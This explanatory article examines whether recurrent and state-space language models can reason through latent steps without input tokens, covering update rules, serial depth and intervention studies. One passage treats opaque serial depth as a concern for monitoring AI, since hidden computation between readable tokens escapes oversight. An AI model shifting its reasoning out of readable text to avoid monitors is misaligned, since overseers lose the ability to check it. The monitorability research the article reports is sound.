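# Can recurrent and state-space models reason without input tokens?

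## Recurrent models and the claim that they could think without input

A language model is a neural network that predicts text. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are whole words or fragments of words. The network turns each token into a vector, a list of perhaps a few thousand numbers. The vector goes through a stack of layers, each of which does arithmetic on it and passes the result on. The model uses the last layer's vector to compute a probability for every token that could come next. The program draws one token using these probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

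To predict well, the model needs information about the earlier tokens, and the main designs differ in how they keep it. The transformer, which most large language models use, keeps a cache of two vectors (a key and a value) for every token in every attention layer. When a new token arrives, the attention layer compares it with all the stored keys and mixes the stored values according to how well their keys match. The keys and values of every earlier token stay available, but the cache grows in proportion to the length of the text. In a recurrent model, each recurrent layer instead has a hidden state, a vector or matrix that it rewrites at every token. This state takes up as much memory after a million tokens as after ten, so any information that does not fit in it is lost.

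Between tokens, a recurrent model holds a compact summary of everything it has read and a rule for updating that summary. *A Survey on Latent Reasoning* (Zhu et al., July 2025) raises the possibility, in half a sentence, that such a model might reason without input by continuing to apply the rule when no token arrives. Evaluating this idea requires some understanding of the update rules.

### Two ways to update a state

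Let $x_t$ be the vector that reaches a recurrent layer at token number $t$. Older recurrent networks follow what Merrill, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Linear RNNs More Parallelizable?*, define as the nonlinear rule:

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, x_t)$$

Here $h_{t-1}$ is the hidden state after the previous token, $h_t$ is the new state, and $f$ is a learned function that stays the same at every token. One of their examples is $h_t = \max(A h_{t-1} + B x_t,\ 0)$. The layer multiplies the old state by a fixed matrix $A$ and the input by a fixed matrix $B$, adds the two, and replaces every negative number with zero, which makes the rule nonlinear. The LSTM (long short-term memory), which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997, also has this form. Its $f$ contains gates, which are numbers between 0 and 1 that set how much of the old memory the layer keeps. The layer computes the gates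 from both the old state and the input.

Most recent recurrent language models follow the linear rule:

$$S_t = A(x_t)\, S_{t-1} + b(x_t)$$

The state $S_t$ is now usually a matrix. The layer computes a matrix $A(x_t)$ and new material $b(x_t)$ from the current input. It multiplies the old state $S_{t-1}$ by $A(x_t)$ and adds $b(x_t)$. This update is "linear" only in the old state. $A$ and $b$ may be complicated functions of $x_t$, but neither depends on $S_{t-1}$.

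In these models, $b$ typically adds an association to the state matrix. The layer computes a key vector $k_t$ and a value vector $v_t$ from the input and adds their product $k_t v_t^\top$ to the state, so that a later query resembling $k_t$ will retrieve something resembling $v_t$. The models differ mostly in their choice of $A$.

| Model | Rule | $A(x_t)$ | Effect on the old state |
|---|---|---|---|
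| LSTM | nonlinear | no such matrix | gates that depend on the old state scale it entry by entry |
| Mamba-2 | linear | $\alpha_t I$ | the whole matrix shrinks by one factor |
| RWKV-7 | linear | $\mathrm{diag}(w_t)$ minus a rank-one matrix | each row fades at its own rate, with a further change along one direction |
| DeltaNet | linear | $I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top$ | the content stored under the key $k_t$ fades and the rest stays |
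| Gated DeltaNet | linear | $\alpha_t (I - \beta_t k_t k_t^\top)$ | as in DeltaNet, and the whole matrix shrinks as well |

In the table, $I$ is the identity matrix, which changes nothing, $\alpha_t$ is a number between 0 and 1, and $\beta_t$ sets how strongly the layer writes. In DeltaNet, for example, suppose the key $k_t$ has length one and the layer adds $\beta_t k_t v_t^\top$ to the state. With $\beta_t = 1$, the matrix $A$ erases exactly what the state held under $k_t$ and the new term replaces it with $v_t$, so a query with $k_t$ returns $v_t$. With $\beta_t = \tfrac{1}{2}$, the same query returns the average of the old value and the new one.

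Mamba and its predecessors are called state-space models because their designers took the equations from control theory, where a "state space" describes a system such as an aircraft by a few changing quantities. DeltaNet and RWKV have different origins but use the same linear rule, so the name also covers them where the differences do not matter.

### Why the linear rule replaced the nonlinear one

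The reason was training speed. A nonlinear recurrent network has to process a training text in order, since computing the state after token 1,000 requires the state after token 999. Graphics processors can do thousands of operations at once, but this sequential work leaves most of that capacity unused. Transformers avoid the problem because the whole text is available during training and attention can process all positions in parallel.

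The linear rule gets around the bottleneck with a bit of algebra. Apply it twice, writing $A_1$ for $A(x_1)$ and so on:

$$S_2 = A_2 A_1 S_0 + (A_2 b_1 + b_2)$$

The result has the same form as a single update, a matrix times the old state plus an added term. Both the matrix $A_2 A_1$ and the term $A_2 b_1 + b_2$ depend only on the inputs, so a processor can compute them without knowing $S_0$. For a text of eight tokens, the processor first merges the updates into four pairs, all at the same time. In the second round it merges the pairs into two groups of four, and in the third it merges those into one update that covers the whole text. A full version of the procedure, known as a parallel scan, also computes the states in between. Merrill and colleagues point out that the number of rounds grows with the logarithm of the length, which comes to 16 to 20 rounds for texts of 64,000 to a million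 tokens. The next layer can then do the same with this layer's outputs.

The trick fails when there is a nonlinear function between the two updates, because in general no small summary of the same form can represent both steps together. Researchers have since found ways to run nonlinear networks partly in parallel by repeated linear approximation, but Merrill and colleagues argue, assuming standard conjectures of complexity theory, that some of the limit on parallelism can't be removed. This matters little when a trained model generates text, because tokens then come one at a time anyway, and linear and nonlinear models both need one update of fixed size per token.

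### Why the number of steps should matter for reasoning

Serial depth is the number of operations in a computation that must happen one after another, however many people or processors share the work. Adding 1,024 numbers takes only ten rounds if 512 people each add a pair, 256 people then add pairs of the results, and so on. But when a computer program runs for a thousand steps, each step may depend on the result of the one before, and nobody knows a way to shorten such runs for programs in general by adding more helpers.

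Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, turn this into a measure for neural networks. They write the network as a circuit of elementary operations with at most two inputs each, and measure the longest path from input to output. Since a wasteful circuit could inflate the result, the definition uses the shallowest circuit of reasonable size that computes the same function. A toy network with one input, one output and two hidden layers of four neurons has a depth of at most 9. For the smallest model they worked through by hand from Gemma 3, Google's family of open models, the upper bound is $4370 + 8 \log_2 T$, where $T$ is the number of tokens. Doubling the length of the text therefore adds only 8 to the bound. A transformer does far more computation on a longer text, but nearly all of the extra computation happens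 in parallel.

Transformers get past this limit by writing a chain of thought, which is intermediate reasoning output as tokens before the answer. Each token goes back in at the bottom layer, so each one gives the model another full pass through the stack. Brown-Cohen and colleagues see this as a reason why transformers have to think out loud to solve hard problems, since in this design only the written tokens carry results from the upper layers back to the lower ones. People who want to monitor AI systems have reason to keep it that way, because they can read the tokens. They are concerned with the *opaque* serial depth, which counts only the stretch of computation between one readable token and the next.

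*An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth* (Sheffield, Westover and colleagues, 2026) makes the definition of "readable" more precise. Roughly, an output is readable if it comes from a model pre-trained to imitate human text and still uses the vocabulary of that training. By the paper's count, the opaque depth of open-weight models mostly rises with the number of layers and has grown slowly in recent years. The paper also cites OpenAI's chief scientist as saying that the depth of the company's current frontier models, including Astra, is within a factor of two of GPT-4's.

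In a stack of $L$ recurrent layers with vectors of width $D$, information can move up to the next layer or sideways to the next token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues bound the depth of such a network by a multiple of $(L + T)\log D$, where $T$ is the length of the text. This bound grows linearly with $T$, while the transformer's grows only with its logarithm. A recurrent network that reads 10,000 tokens could in principle carry out a chain of 10,000 dependent updates without writing any tokens. Brown-Cohen and colleagues conclude that developers may want to avoid recurrent architectures to keep models' reasoning legible.

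For the linear rule, however, that bound is far too loose. The scan that speeds up training is a circuit that computes the same states in a number of rounds that grows with $\log T$, and depth is defined by the shallowest circuit available. Linear models therefore trade most of their serial depth along the text for fast training, and any claim that extra updates will let them reason further has to account for that loss.

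A second limit applies to both rules. The state changes once per token, so a fifty-token puzzle gets fifty updates whether it is easy or hard. To make more updates than the question has tokens, a model must either write tokens of its own or update its state without any.

### What the survey claims

The survey by Zhu and colleagues covers latent reasoning, which takes place in a model's internal vectors and never appears as text. It distinguishes "vertical" methods, which run the same layers repeatedly over a token, from "horizontal" methods (section 3.2), which rely on a hidden state that develops along the text. The argument for horizontal methods is that very deep networks are hard to train, because the learning signal tends to explode or vanish as it passes through the layers, whereas a text can easily run to millions of tokens. A model could then use steps along the text in place of additional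 layers.

The survey divides these models into two groups, linear-state and gradient-state. Linear-state models include Mamba-2, GLA, RWKV-6 and HGRN2. Gradient-state models, which include TTT, Titans and Atlas, treat the hidden state as a small set of weights and each update as a training step. DeltaNet and gated DeltaNet fit both descriptions. According to the opening of section 3.2, the methods in both groups have "not yet produced evidence demonstrating enhanced reasoning capabilities", but their theoretical properties suggest a significant role in the future because repeatedly updating a state resembles stacking layers.

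Section 3.2.2, on the gradient-state group, ends by repeating the concession and then makes the entire claim in one clause: the theoretical properties of "these models" suggest "significant potential, particularly for enabling self-iteration in the absence of input tokens".

The claim's scope is a little uncertain. Read strictly, "these models" refers only to the gradient-state models that the subsection has just described, but read with the opening of section 3.2, it also includes the linear-state models. The difference matters because DeltaNet's update is linear in the old state, while the updates of some other gradient-state models are not. The LSTM and its relatives fall outside both groups, although their nonlinear update rule seems best suited to thinking without input.

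The survey gives no proof or experiment for the clause, and no formula for an update without a token. Its nearest argument, in a later section on trading time for depth, is that each *additional token* performs one more step of refinement, so it depends on new tokens. That section also uses the word "self-iterations", but for a different procedure, in which Schöne and colleagues run a state-space block several times on the same token until its output settles. Three months after the survey, its first author and 32 co-authors released Ouro (Zhu, 2025), a family of language models that iterate in the vertical direction, passing each token through the same layers several times. They report that the versions with 1.4 and 2.6 billion parameters match models of up to 12 billion on a wide range of benchmarks. Ouro is evidence for repeating layers, but not for or against updating a hidden state without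 new tokens.

The clause is hard to take literally because both update rules contain $x_t$. If no token arrives, there is no $x_t$, and the layer cannot compute $A(x_t)$ or $b(x_t)$ until a designer chooses a substitute, such as zeros, a placeholder, or the model's own last output. That choice may determine whether a further update computes anything new or only rearranges, or slowly erases, what the state already held. Whichever substitute the designer chooses, someone still has to run a recurrent language model that way and test whether its answers improve.

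## What counts as a step without input, and what would show reasoning

Suppose a recurrent model updates its state by the rule $S_t = F(S_{t-1}, x_t)$ for each ordinary token $x_t$, and reaches the state $S_T$ after reading a question of $T$ tokens. In self-iteration, the model updates this state again without a new token. Researchers have used "thinking without input" and similar phrases for procedures that handle the token input to $F$ in quite different ways.

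### Four kinds of step

A *blank step* puts nothing in the slot, or zeros, or a placeholder vector $c$ that is always the same:

$$S_{T+1} = F(S_T, c)$$

Since $c$ never changes, ten blank steps apply the same function to the state ten times. Any information about the question that these steps use must already be in $S_T$. This suggests a standard for judging the other procedures. An update is strictly input-free if the hidden state is the only part of it that can differ from one question to the next.

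A *replay step* puts an earlier token back in the slot, so the new state is $F(S_T, x_j)$ for some $j \le T$. This adds no new information, but a fixed-size state will usually have lost part of the question on the first reading, and replay gives the model another chance to store it. Better memory alone may therefore explain any improvement in the answers. All replay fails the strict standard, including offline replay, in which a model rereads its context before receiving the question.

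In December 2024 Hao and colleagues introduced Coconut, a method in which a transformer's last-layer vector becomes its next input, without choosing a word in between. This kind of update is a *feedback step*, $F(S_T, y_T)$, where $y_T$ is the model's own previous output vector. Choosing a word would reduce the thousands of numbers in $y_T$ to one choice from the vocabulary, while feedback carries all of them from the last layer back to the first. A feedback step is not strictly input-free, because $y_T$ differs from question to question. But the model computed $y_T$ itself, so in a purely recurrent model the state and the output vector evolve together as a closed loop.

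A *layer loop* (the survey's "vertical" method) leaves the slot unchanged and repeats layers, which update the current token's vector. Even a transformer, which has no recurrent hidden state, can do this. *Latent Chain-of-Thought?* (Lu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) examines the inner workings of one looped transformer, Huginn-3.5B, which has two entry layers, four layers that repeat, and two exit layers. Each pass through the repeating layers also takes in the entry layers' output, so the token's content comes back each time. Other researchers have looped Mamba layers in a similar way. In both designs the loop works on a token the model has just received, so it is not strictly input-free.

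| Kind of step | What enters the update | What changes | Input-free in the strict sense? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blank step | nothing, zeros or a constant placeholder | the hidden state | yes, if the model has no attention cache |
| Replay step | input the model has already received | the hidden state | no |
| Feedback step | the model's previous output vector | the hidden state and the next output vector | no, although nothing comes from outside |
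| Layer loop | the current token's vector, in some designs with the token's original content again | the vector at that position | no |

In *The Topological Trouble With Transformers*, Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu (2026) classify recurrent models differently, by whether the recurrence runs over depth (up the stack), over steps (along the text) or over both, and by the ratio of input tokens to recurrence steps. A looped transformer recurs over depth with a ratio above one, because each loop covers many tokens in parallel. Mamba, DeltaNet and RWKV-7 recur over steps and take in one token per update. Coconut recurs over both with a ratio below one, because it can make several steps for each token it receives.

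In this scheme, a model that keeps updating its hidden state while no token arrives is classed as recurrent over steps, with a ratio below one. The only example in that cell is DeltaProduct, a relative of DeltaNet that makes several updates per token, all computed from that token. Mozer and colleagues suggest exploring another design that would belong there, in which a layer's activation iterates until it converges before the model moves to the next token. This design is about as close as their taxonomy comes to the survey's idea of self-iteration.

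The ratio does not show what drives the extra steps, so blank steps and replay steps fall in the same cell. A low ratio also does not guarantee more serial depth. Mozer and colleagues define a recurrence step as a dependency that prevents a model from training on all positions in parallel, but they count one recurrence step per token for Mamba and DeltaNet. For linear models, the ratio therefore includes updates that the parallel scan can merge.

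Looping over depth also has a limit. Mozer and colleagues point out that if each new state depends on the previous one in an arbitrary way, a looped transformer must compute each state higher in the stack than the last. With enough tokens, it runs out of layers, however many loops the designer has added. A recurrent model doesn't have this limit because its hidden state stays in the same layer.

### Cases that strain the definitions

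A step whose input is always the same placeholder token counts as blank, even if training has given that token a useful vector. The vector might work something like a command to keep searching, but it would be identical for every question and so contain no information about the current one.

A silent clock is harder to classify. Suppose the slot holds the number of steps the model has waited, starting from zero at the end of each question. At step seven the input is 7 whatever the question was, so the hidden state is still the only thing that differs between questions, and the update is strictly input-free. It is not a blank step, however, because the function changes every time. With a clock the model can learn a list of different operations and carry them out in order, much as a computer works through a program, while blank steps repeat one operation. An experimenter who adds a clock should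 therefore also run the model without it. (A clock that measures real waiting time is an ordinary input, since it carries a fact about the world.)

A hidden state that changes in an orderly way during blank steps may only be keeping time. *Character-Level Language Modeling with Hierarchical Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) gives equations for adding an external clock signal to any recurrent network, but networks can also develop their own clocks. In *Interval timing in deep reinforcement learning agents* (2019), an agent with an LSTM had to measure the time between two cues and then reproduce it, and its 128 memory cells developed a counter that built up during the wait. *Halting in Recurrent Sequence Models* (2026) describes networks that output several copies of a sequence and then stop on their own. Their hidden states encoded the number of steps remaining. When the researchers shifted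 a state to the value it would have with one fewer copy to go, the network stopped one copy early, and every copy it made was correct.

A game agent takes a replay step when it sees the same screen again, as agents did in some experiments on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle. The screen shows the whole position, so the agent can read the board at every step and doesn't have to remember it. *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks* (2016) uses the same arrangement for general sequences. The network receives the same input vector on each extra update, along with a one-bit flag that marks whether the input is new. Without the flag, it could not distinguish two identical inputs in a row from two updates on one input.

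A model may also access its prompt again without being fed the tokens a second time. A transformer does this at every position through its attention cache, so a placeholder token in a transformer is not strictly input-free, although the same token in a purely recurrent model is. Hybrid models, which mix attention layers with recurrent ones, have the same problem, so blank steps test the hidden state by itself only if the experimenter blocks attention to the prompt.

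### When extra steps count as reasoning

Extra steps count as reasoning here if accuracy rises with the number of steps, and rises most on problems that need more serial depth, while parameters, training data and total compute are held equal. A change in the model's state is not enough on its own.

Some puzzles list statements such as "A is B" and ask which of two endpoints one can reach from a given start. If a model extends its search by one link per step, its accuracy on four-link problems should stop rising after about four steps, and its accuracy on twelve-link problems should keep rising until about twelve. If both instead rise by the same amount after one step, the improvement probably has another cause. The state may only have settled into a form that the output layer can use more easily.

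The controls rule out simpler explanations. A model with more parameters can store more facts and rules of thumb, and training on worked solutions gives a model extra help. Compute needs the most care, because extra steps always add arithmetic, which can help even when none of it forms a longer chain. The ideal comparison model does the same amount of arithmetic in parallel. For a transformer with feedback steps, *pause tokens* (identical placeholders before the answer) come close to this. Six pause tokens add about as much arithmetic as six feedback steps, but the model processes them in parallel, so none has to wait for the last layer's output at the previous token.

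The number of links only approximates serial depth. Merging pairs, as with the sum of 1,024 numbers, can determine whether a string of $n$ digits contains an odd number of ones in only $\log_2 n$ rounds, even though the task looks sequential. Mozer and colleagues give this example and note that transformers often learn such shortcuts. A similar method finds paths by doubling their length each round, so twelve links might take only about four rounds. An experimenter therefore needs to know which method the model uses before concluding much from the shape of the curve.

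Even if accuracy rises with extra steps, the steps themselves may contribute little, because training a model to take them also changes its weights, and the new weights may produce the improvement. One test is to alter or delete the intermediate state and see whether the answer gets worse. Another is to run more steps than the model took in training. A model that has learned a repeatable rule should still answer correctly after a few extra steps and might solve longer problems, whereas one that has learned a fixed routine for exactly six steps may fail at seven. That failure would not prove that the first six steps contributed nothing, though.

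### Deleting the latent steps

Researchers who study transformers have done most of these checks, and their results show how easily such experiments can mislead. In *Demystifying Hidden-State Recurrence*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained Switch, a version of the open model Qwen3-8B that can pause its writing, take some feedback steps and then resume. It marks each pause and each return to writing with special tokens, so the researchers know where the latent steps are. On the 500 mathematics problems of the MATH-500 benchmark, Switch scored 79.3%, against 53.6% for the best earlier feedback method on the same base model. That margin is weak evidence for latent reasoning because Switch also wrote an average of 1,721 visible tokens per problem, while the earlier method wrote about 12. A version that the team trained to reason only in writing scored slightly higher than Switch, at 80.6%.

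Interventions provide more direct evidence. Yang and colleagues took problems that Switch had originally solved with latent steps, so accuracy started at 100% by construction. They then either replaced the vector that Switch feeds back to itself or skipped the latent step. Accuracy fell to 33.3% when they replaced the vector with zeros, to 90.5% when they used a random vector of the same magnitude, and to 81.0% when they skipped the step. They conclude that the step performs a specific computation that the answer depends on.

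The numbers support a much weaker conclusion. If the vector's content mattered much, a random vector should have been nearly as harmful as zeros, but it was less harmful than skipping the step. The comparison is also biased because it includes only problems the model had solved, so any disturbance can only lower accuracy. Over all problems, accuracy was 72% with the random vector and 70% with the step skipped, and the same training run had scored 72.6% in its normal evaluation. The selected subset may also have been very small. Its three percentages match 7, 19 and 17 correct answers out of 21 problems, although any multiple of 21 would also fit.

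Switch does not show a chain of latent steps either. Yang and colleagues found that at every step the model assigned a probability of about 99% or more to leaving latent mode, and that it stayed for four steps only because they forced it to. According to their analysis, the useful computation happens in a single transition when the model enters latent mode.

In *The Weight of Silence*, Kshirsagar (2026) ran a fuller set of interventions on a chess model and drew the opposite conclusion. He started with Qwen3-14B and 12,002 chess positions with written explanations, and gradually replaced the first sections of each explanation with a total of four feedback steps. He then applied reinforcement learning, which strengthens rewarded behaviour, and rewarded first legal moves and then good ones. On 100 test positions, the share of legal moves rose from 48% to 61%. The model did not become a stronger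 player, since it still found the chess engine's best move only about 9% of the time.

Kshirsagar applied the same changes to the latent vectors before and after reinforcement learning. When he reran the final model with the latent vectors unchanged, 58% of its moves were legal instead of 61%, which he attributes to small numerical differences between runs.

| Change to the latent vectors | Switch: correct answers on the selected subset | Chess: legal moves before reinforcement learning | Chess: legal moves after |
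|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 48% | 58% |
| One average vector for every board | not tested | 48% | 58% |
| Random vectors of matched norm | 90.5% | 48% | 60% |
| Steps removed | 81.0% | 44% | 57% |
| Steps removed, padding in their place | not tested | 39% | 53% |
| All zeros | 33.3% | 1% | 9% |

Reinforcement learning added 10 points with the latent steps and 13 without them, so the improvement must lie in the weights, as Kshirsagar concludes. He also found almost nothing in the latent vectors for the model to use, because they hardly depended on the board. Vectors from different boards had a cosine similarity of about 0.99, where 1 means that they point in exactly the same direction.

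In the chess model, replacing the vectors with zeros did far more damage than removing the steps, so zeros must do harm beyond deleting whatever the vectors contained. A zero vector is an input that the network never received in training. That may well explain the effect of zeros on Switch too, and reporting only the zeros would have given a dramatic result in both cases.

Kshirsagar repeated the interventions on the final model with 1,000 positions. Removing the steps now caused a small but statistically reliable drop in performance, while substituting average or random vectors still caused no detectable drop. These results come from one training run in one domain, but they show that a model can learn to take latent steps and improve even though very little of the improvement comes from those steps, so the same check is necessary elsewhere.

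### Looking for stages and transplanting states

A researcher can also try to read a state instead of deleting it. Lu and colleagues did this with Huginn, using sums such as $2 \times 3 + 1$, where the model has to find 6 before it can get 7. They told it to answer immediately and let it loop 16 times. After each loop, they translated the current vector into a ranking of possible next tokens. If Huginn worked in stages, 6 should have risen in the ranking before 7.

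On 67 such questions that Huginn answered correctly, both numbers climbed quickly in the first few loops, with the final answer ahead. At around the sixth loop, the other number moved ahead in most examples. This might mean that the model was re-evaluating the answer, but Lu and colleagues did not pursue this. They found the readings unreliable in general, since one method of translating a given layer's vector produced numbers while another produced unrelated words from the same vector. They do not rule out latent reasoning that their tools could not detect.

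Their accuracy figures are easier to interpret. On GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems, Huginn without written reasoning scored 3.11% with 4 loops and 4.93% with 32, or 41 and 65 of the 1,319 test questions. More loops, up to 256, didn't improve the score further. With written reasoning and 64 loops, the same model scored 24.87% under strict marking and 38.13% under lenient marking. Extra loops therefore raised accuracy at first, but far less than written reasoning did.

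Readable patterns can also mislead in the other direction. An earlier study found that CODI, another feedback method, seemed to alternate between storing results and computing with them. In *Observable Patterns Are Not Explanations*, Aswal and colleagues (2026) ran the same analysis on matched models without CODI's recurrence or its training curriculum and saw the same alternation. Such a pattern is therefore weak evidence of reasoning unless it disappears in a control model that cannot iterate.

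Of these studies, *Not All Thinking Is Created Equal* (Cheng and Zhang, 2026) gives the best evidence that a latent procedure contributes to a model's answers. It combines controls with interventions. Cheng and Zhang trained five versions of one four-layer transformer from scratch on the "A is B" puzzles described above, with the same 400,000 problems and the same training budget. One version answered immediately, one wrote out a proof first, and one had six pause tokens. The other two had six latent positions, in which each output became the next input. The "full" version could also attend to the question when it answered, while the "bottleneck" version had to answer from the six latent vectors alone.

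The training problems were three to six links long. On problems of seven to twelve links, the two latent versions had the highest accuracy, well above the pause-token version. The version with written proofs did worst, although it was the only one trained on worked solutions. Cheng and Zhang traced part of the difference to shortcuts. In the training data, correct endpoints tended to have fewer incoming links than wrong ones. When the researchers reversed this pattern without changing the solution, the accuracy of the immediate and pause-token versions shifted strongly, while that of the latent versions changed much less.

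They then tested the latent vectors by transplanting them. For each puzzle, they made a twin by swapping the destinations of two links at a chosen distance from the start, which made the other endpoint correct. They copied one latent vector from the twin's run into the original run, ran the remaining steps, and checked whether the model gave the twin's answer. A search that spreads outward from the start should respond to a nearby change at early steps and to a distant change only at later ones. This pattern was clear in the bottleneck version, fainter in the full version, and absent with pause tokens.

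Transplanting is more informative than zeroing because it should produce a particular wrong answer, which general damage to the network would not reliably do. Cheng and Zhang also narrowed the procedure to 8 of the 20 components that take part in the latent steps. On new problems of seven to twelve links, these eight alone matched the full model's choice 90.9% of the time, compared with 55.8% for eight random components.

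Their evidence on extra steps is weaker. When the number of latent positions changed from the trained six to five or seven, the bottleneck version kept its accuracy, while the full version lost accuracy at five and the pause-token version at seven. This is consistent with a rule that the model can repeat, and Cheng and Zhang note that one step can cover more than one link. But the bottleneck version's accuracy did not rise with more steps, and the range is too narrow to show whether twelve steps would solve longer puzzles. They also acknowledge that the models are tiny and the puzzles artificial.

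The search also relied on the input, because at every latent step an attention head looked up links in the cached puzzle. A recurrent model taking blank steps would need to have the whole puzzle in its hidden state before it began.

In a transformer, a researcher can delete a latent vector and leave the question intact in the cache. A recurrent model keeps the question and any intermediate results in the same state, so setting that state to zero erases both, and the resulting drop in accuracy would not show whether the model had been reasoning. Transplanting the whole state from a run on another question has the same flaw, because it brings that question with it. The nearest equivalent of skipping the steps is to make the model answer from $S_T$, its state before the blank steps. To test what those steps added, a researcher could keep $S_T$ and alter only the change $S_{T+k} - S_T$ that $k$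 blank steps produced, for example by substituting a random change of the same size.

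## What a linear state does when no input arrives

Every blank step in a linear recurrent layer uses the same matrix $A(c)$ and the same added term $b(c)$, because both depend only on the placeholder $c$. With $A$ and $b$ as shorthand for them, two blank steps give

$$S_{t+2} = A(A S_t + b) + b = A^2 S_t + (I + A)\,b$$

and $k$ blank steps give

$$S_{t+k} = A^k S_t + (I + A + \dots + A^{k-1})\,b$$

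*Unlocking State-Tracking in Linear RNNs Through Negative Eigenvalues* (Grazzi, Siems and colleagues, 2024) uses this formula to prove limits on what linear models can count. Its test input is a long string of ones. A layer that reads the same symbol repeatedly is effectively taking blank steps, so the results apply here directly.

If two questions leave the model in states $S$ and $S'$, then after $k$ blank steps the states differ by $A^k(S - S')$, because the term with $b$ is the same for both and cancels. The state after $k$ blank steps therefore depends on the question only through $A^k S$.

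### Ten blank steps in numbers

In Mamba-2, $A$ is a single number $\alpha$ times the identity. Suppose that $\alpha = 0.9$, $b = 0$, and two entries of the state are 4 and 2. Since $0.9^{10} \approx 0.35$, ten blank steps shrink every entry to about 35% of its size without changing the ratios between entries, so these two become 1.39 and 0.70. The output may change even less, because the layer usually normalises what it reads from the state, which removes its overall size.

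With a nonzero $b$, the placeholder gradually replaces the information about the question in the state. If $b$ adds 0.1 to both entries at each step, they become 2.05 and 1.35 after ten steps. After a hundred steps both are within about 0.0001 of 1, and almost nothing in the state shows that one was originally twice the other.

A layer can also keep its state unchanged for any number of steps if $\alpha = 1$ and $b = 0$. The functions that compute the gates never reach exactly 0 or 1, but Grazzi and colleagues note that finite-precision number formats can include these values.

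In DeltaNet, the placeholder produces a key $k$, a value $v$ and a writing strength $\beta$. With $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$, each blank step moves the content under $k$ halfway towards $v$ and leaves the rest of the memory unchanged. After ten steps, 1/1024 of the old content is left. One step with $\beta = 1023/1024$ would have had the same result. *DeltaProduct* (Siems, Carstensen and colleagues, 2025) shows that any number of updates with the same key is equivalent to one update with a different $\beta$.

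The designs so far only hold or fade what the state contains. In the language of linear algebra, the eigenvalues of $A$ lie between 0 and 1, where an eigenvalue is the factor by which a matrix stretches a direction that it does not turn. Doubling the range of $\beta$ allows an eigenvalue of $-1$, which flips a sign. Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Olmo Hybrid*, illustrate this with the key $(1, -1)/\sqrt{2}$. With $\beta = 2$,

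$$I - 2kk^\top = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \\ 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}$$

This matrix swaps two rows of the state. Their sum stays the same and their difference changes sign. The next blank step swaps them back, so after ten steps the rows are where they started.

A layer that makes two updates per token can rotate its state in one blank step, because two different reflections in a row make a rotation. If each rotation is a third of a turn, the state returns to where it started every three steps.

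| Blank update, with $b = 0$ | State after one step | State after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| Decay, $\alpha = 0.9$ | 90% of every entry | 35% of every entry |
| Closed gate | unchanged | unchanged |
| DeltaNet, $\beta = \tfrac{1}{2}$ | half the content under one key | 0.1% of the content under that key, the rest intact |
| Reflection, $\beta = 2$ | two rows swapped | unchanged |
| Rotation by 120° | a third of a turn | a third of a turn |

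### One fixed map for every question

In a single layer, $k$ blank steps multiply the state by one matrix and add one constant term. Both depend only on the weights, the placeholder and $k$, so a designer can compute them before any question arrives.

Computing $A^k$ takes far fewer than $k$ multiplications. To get $A^{1000}$, a program squares $A$ to get $A^2$, squares the result to get $A^4$, and reaches $A^{512}$ after nine squarings. Five more multiplications combine the powers 512, 256, 128, 64, 32 and 8, which add up to 1,000. The same procedure gives the added term. The designer can then store the result as an ordinary weight matrix and delete the blank steps, so a thousand blank steps add no more serial depth than one matrix multiplication.

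For the puzzles made of statements like "A is B", a state matrix $S$ could store each link with its starting point as a key and its endpoint as a value. With suitable vectors, squaring $S$ would give all the two-link connections, and squaring the result would give the four-link ones. A blank step cannot do this squaring because it multiplies the state by $A$, which comes from the placeholder and is the same for every puzzle, and no fixed matrix can turn every $S$ into $S^2$.

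A silent clock makes $A$ change from step to step, but the product $A(10)A(9)\cdots A(1)$, which replaces $A^{10}$, is still the same for every question, so the same limit applies.

Rounding limits a layer further. Grazzi and colleagues show that if every eigenvalue of $A$ is real and nonnegative, the state in finite precision eventually stops changing. If all are real but some are negative, it eventually alternates between at most two values. They simplify the rounding by computing the powers exactly and converting the results afterwards. Their proof does not establish how soon this happens, and the value the state settles on can still depend on the question.

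### Making each update do more

Negative eigenvalues achieve little when the input never changes but matter a great deal when it does. Grazzi and colleagues tested this with parity, the task of deciding whether a string contains an odd number of ones. A layer can solve it with a single number that changes sign at every 1 and stays the same at every 0. They trained models on strings of up to 40 digits and tested them on strings of 40 to 256 digits, using a scale where random guessing scores 0 and perfect accuracy scores 1. In the best of three runs, ordinary Mamba scored 0.000 and ordinary DeltaNet scored 0.017. Both scored 1.000 when their eigenvalues could go down to $-1$.

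In *Olmo Hybrid*, Merrill and colleagues found the same pattern on a harder task, in which a model has to track five variables through a series of reassignments in a short program. They trained four-layer models on up to 64 reassignments. At 128, a gated DeltaNet with negative eigenvalues answered every test question correctly, while the same network without them was right 22% of the time, which is close to chance. Allowing negative eigenvalues adds almost no overhead, and their 7-billion-parameter language model does so. According to Merrill and colleagues, other large hybrids such as Qwen 3.5 and Kimi Linear don't allow them, so a constant placeholder could only make the states in their lowest recurrent layers persist or decay.

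DeltaProduct goes further by deriving $n_h$ keys, values and writing strengths from each token and applying them in turn, so that

$$A(x_t) = (I - \beta_{n_h} k_{n_h} k_{n_h}^\top)\cdots(I - \beta_1 k_1 k_1^\top)$$

The keys must differ, or the product collapses as described above. With negative eigenvalues, each factor can swap two items. Any rearrangement of $m$ items takes at most $m - 1$ swaps, so $n_h$ updates let one layer carry out any rearrangement of $n_h + 1$ items at a single token. In experiments by Siems and colleagues, one layer with two updates per token learned to track rearrangements of three items, while models with one update per token needed three layers. Running time grows in proportion to $n_h$, although the layer can skip an update by setting its $\beta$ to zero.

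The swaps here do not have to be followed one by one. They multiply into a single matrix that depends only on the token, and the parallel scan then treats this matrix like any other. DeltaProduct therefore gives each step a wider choice of matrices without making the chain of nonlinear operations any longer. (Each of its updates is also a small step of gradient descent on a memory error, which matters for a later argument.)

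In all these results, the linear rule gets its power from multiplying *different* matrices in an order that the input determines. During a run of blank steps, a single layer multiplies by the same matrix each time. For example, a layer that rotates its state by $1/m$ of a turn whenever it reads a 1 can count ones modulo $m$. With a constant placeholder as input, the same layer only counts the blank steps.

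### What changes when layers are stacked

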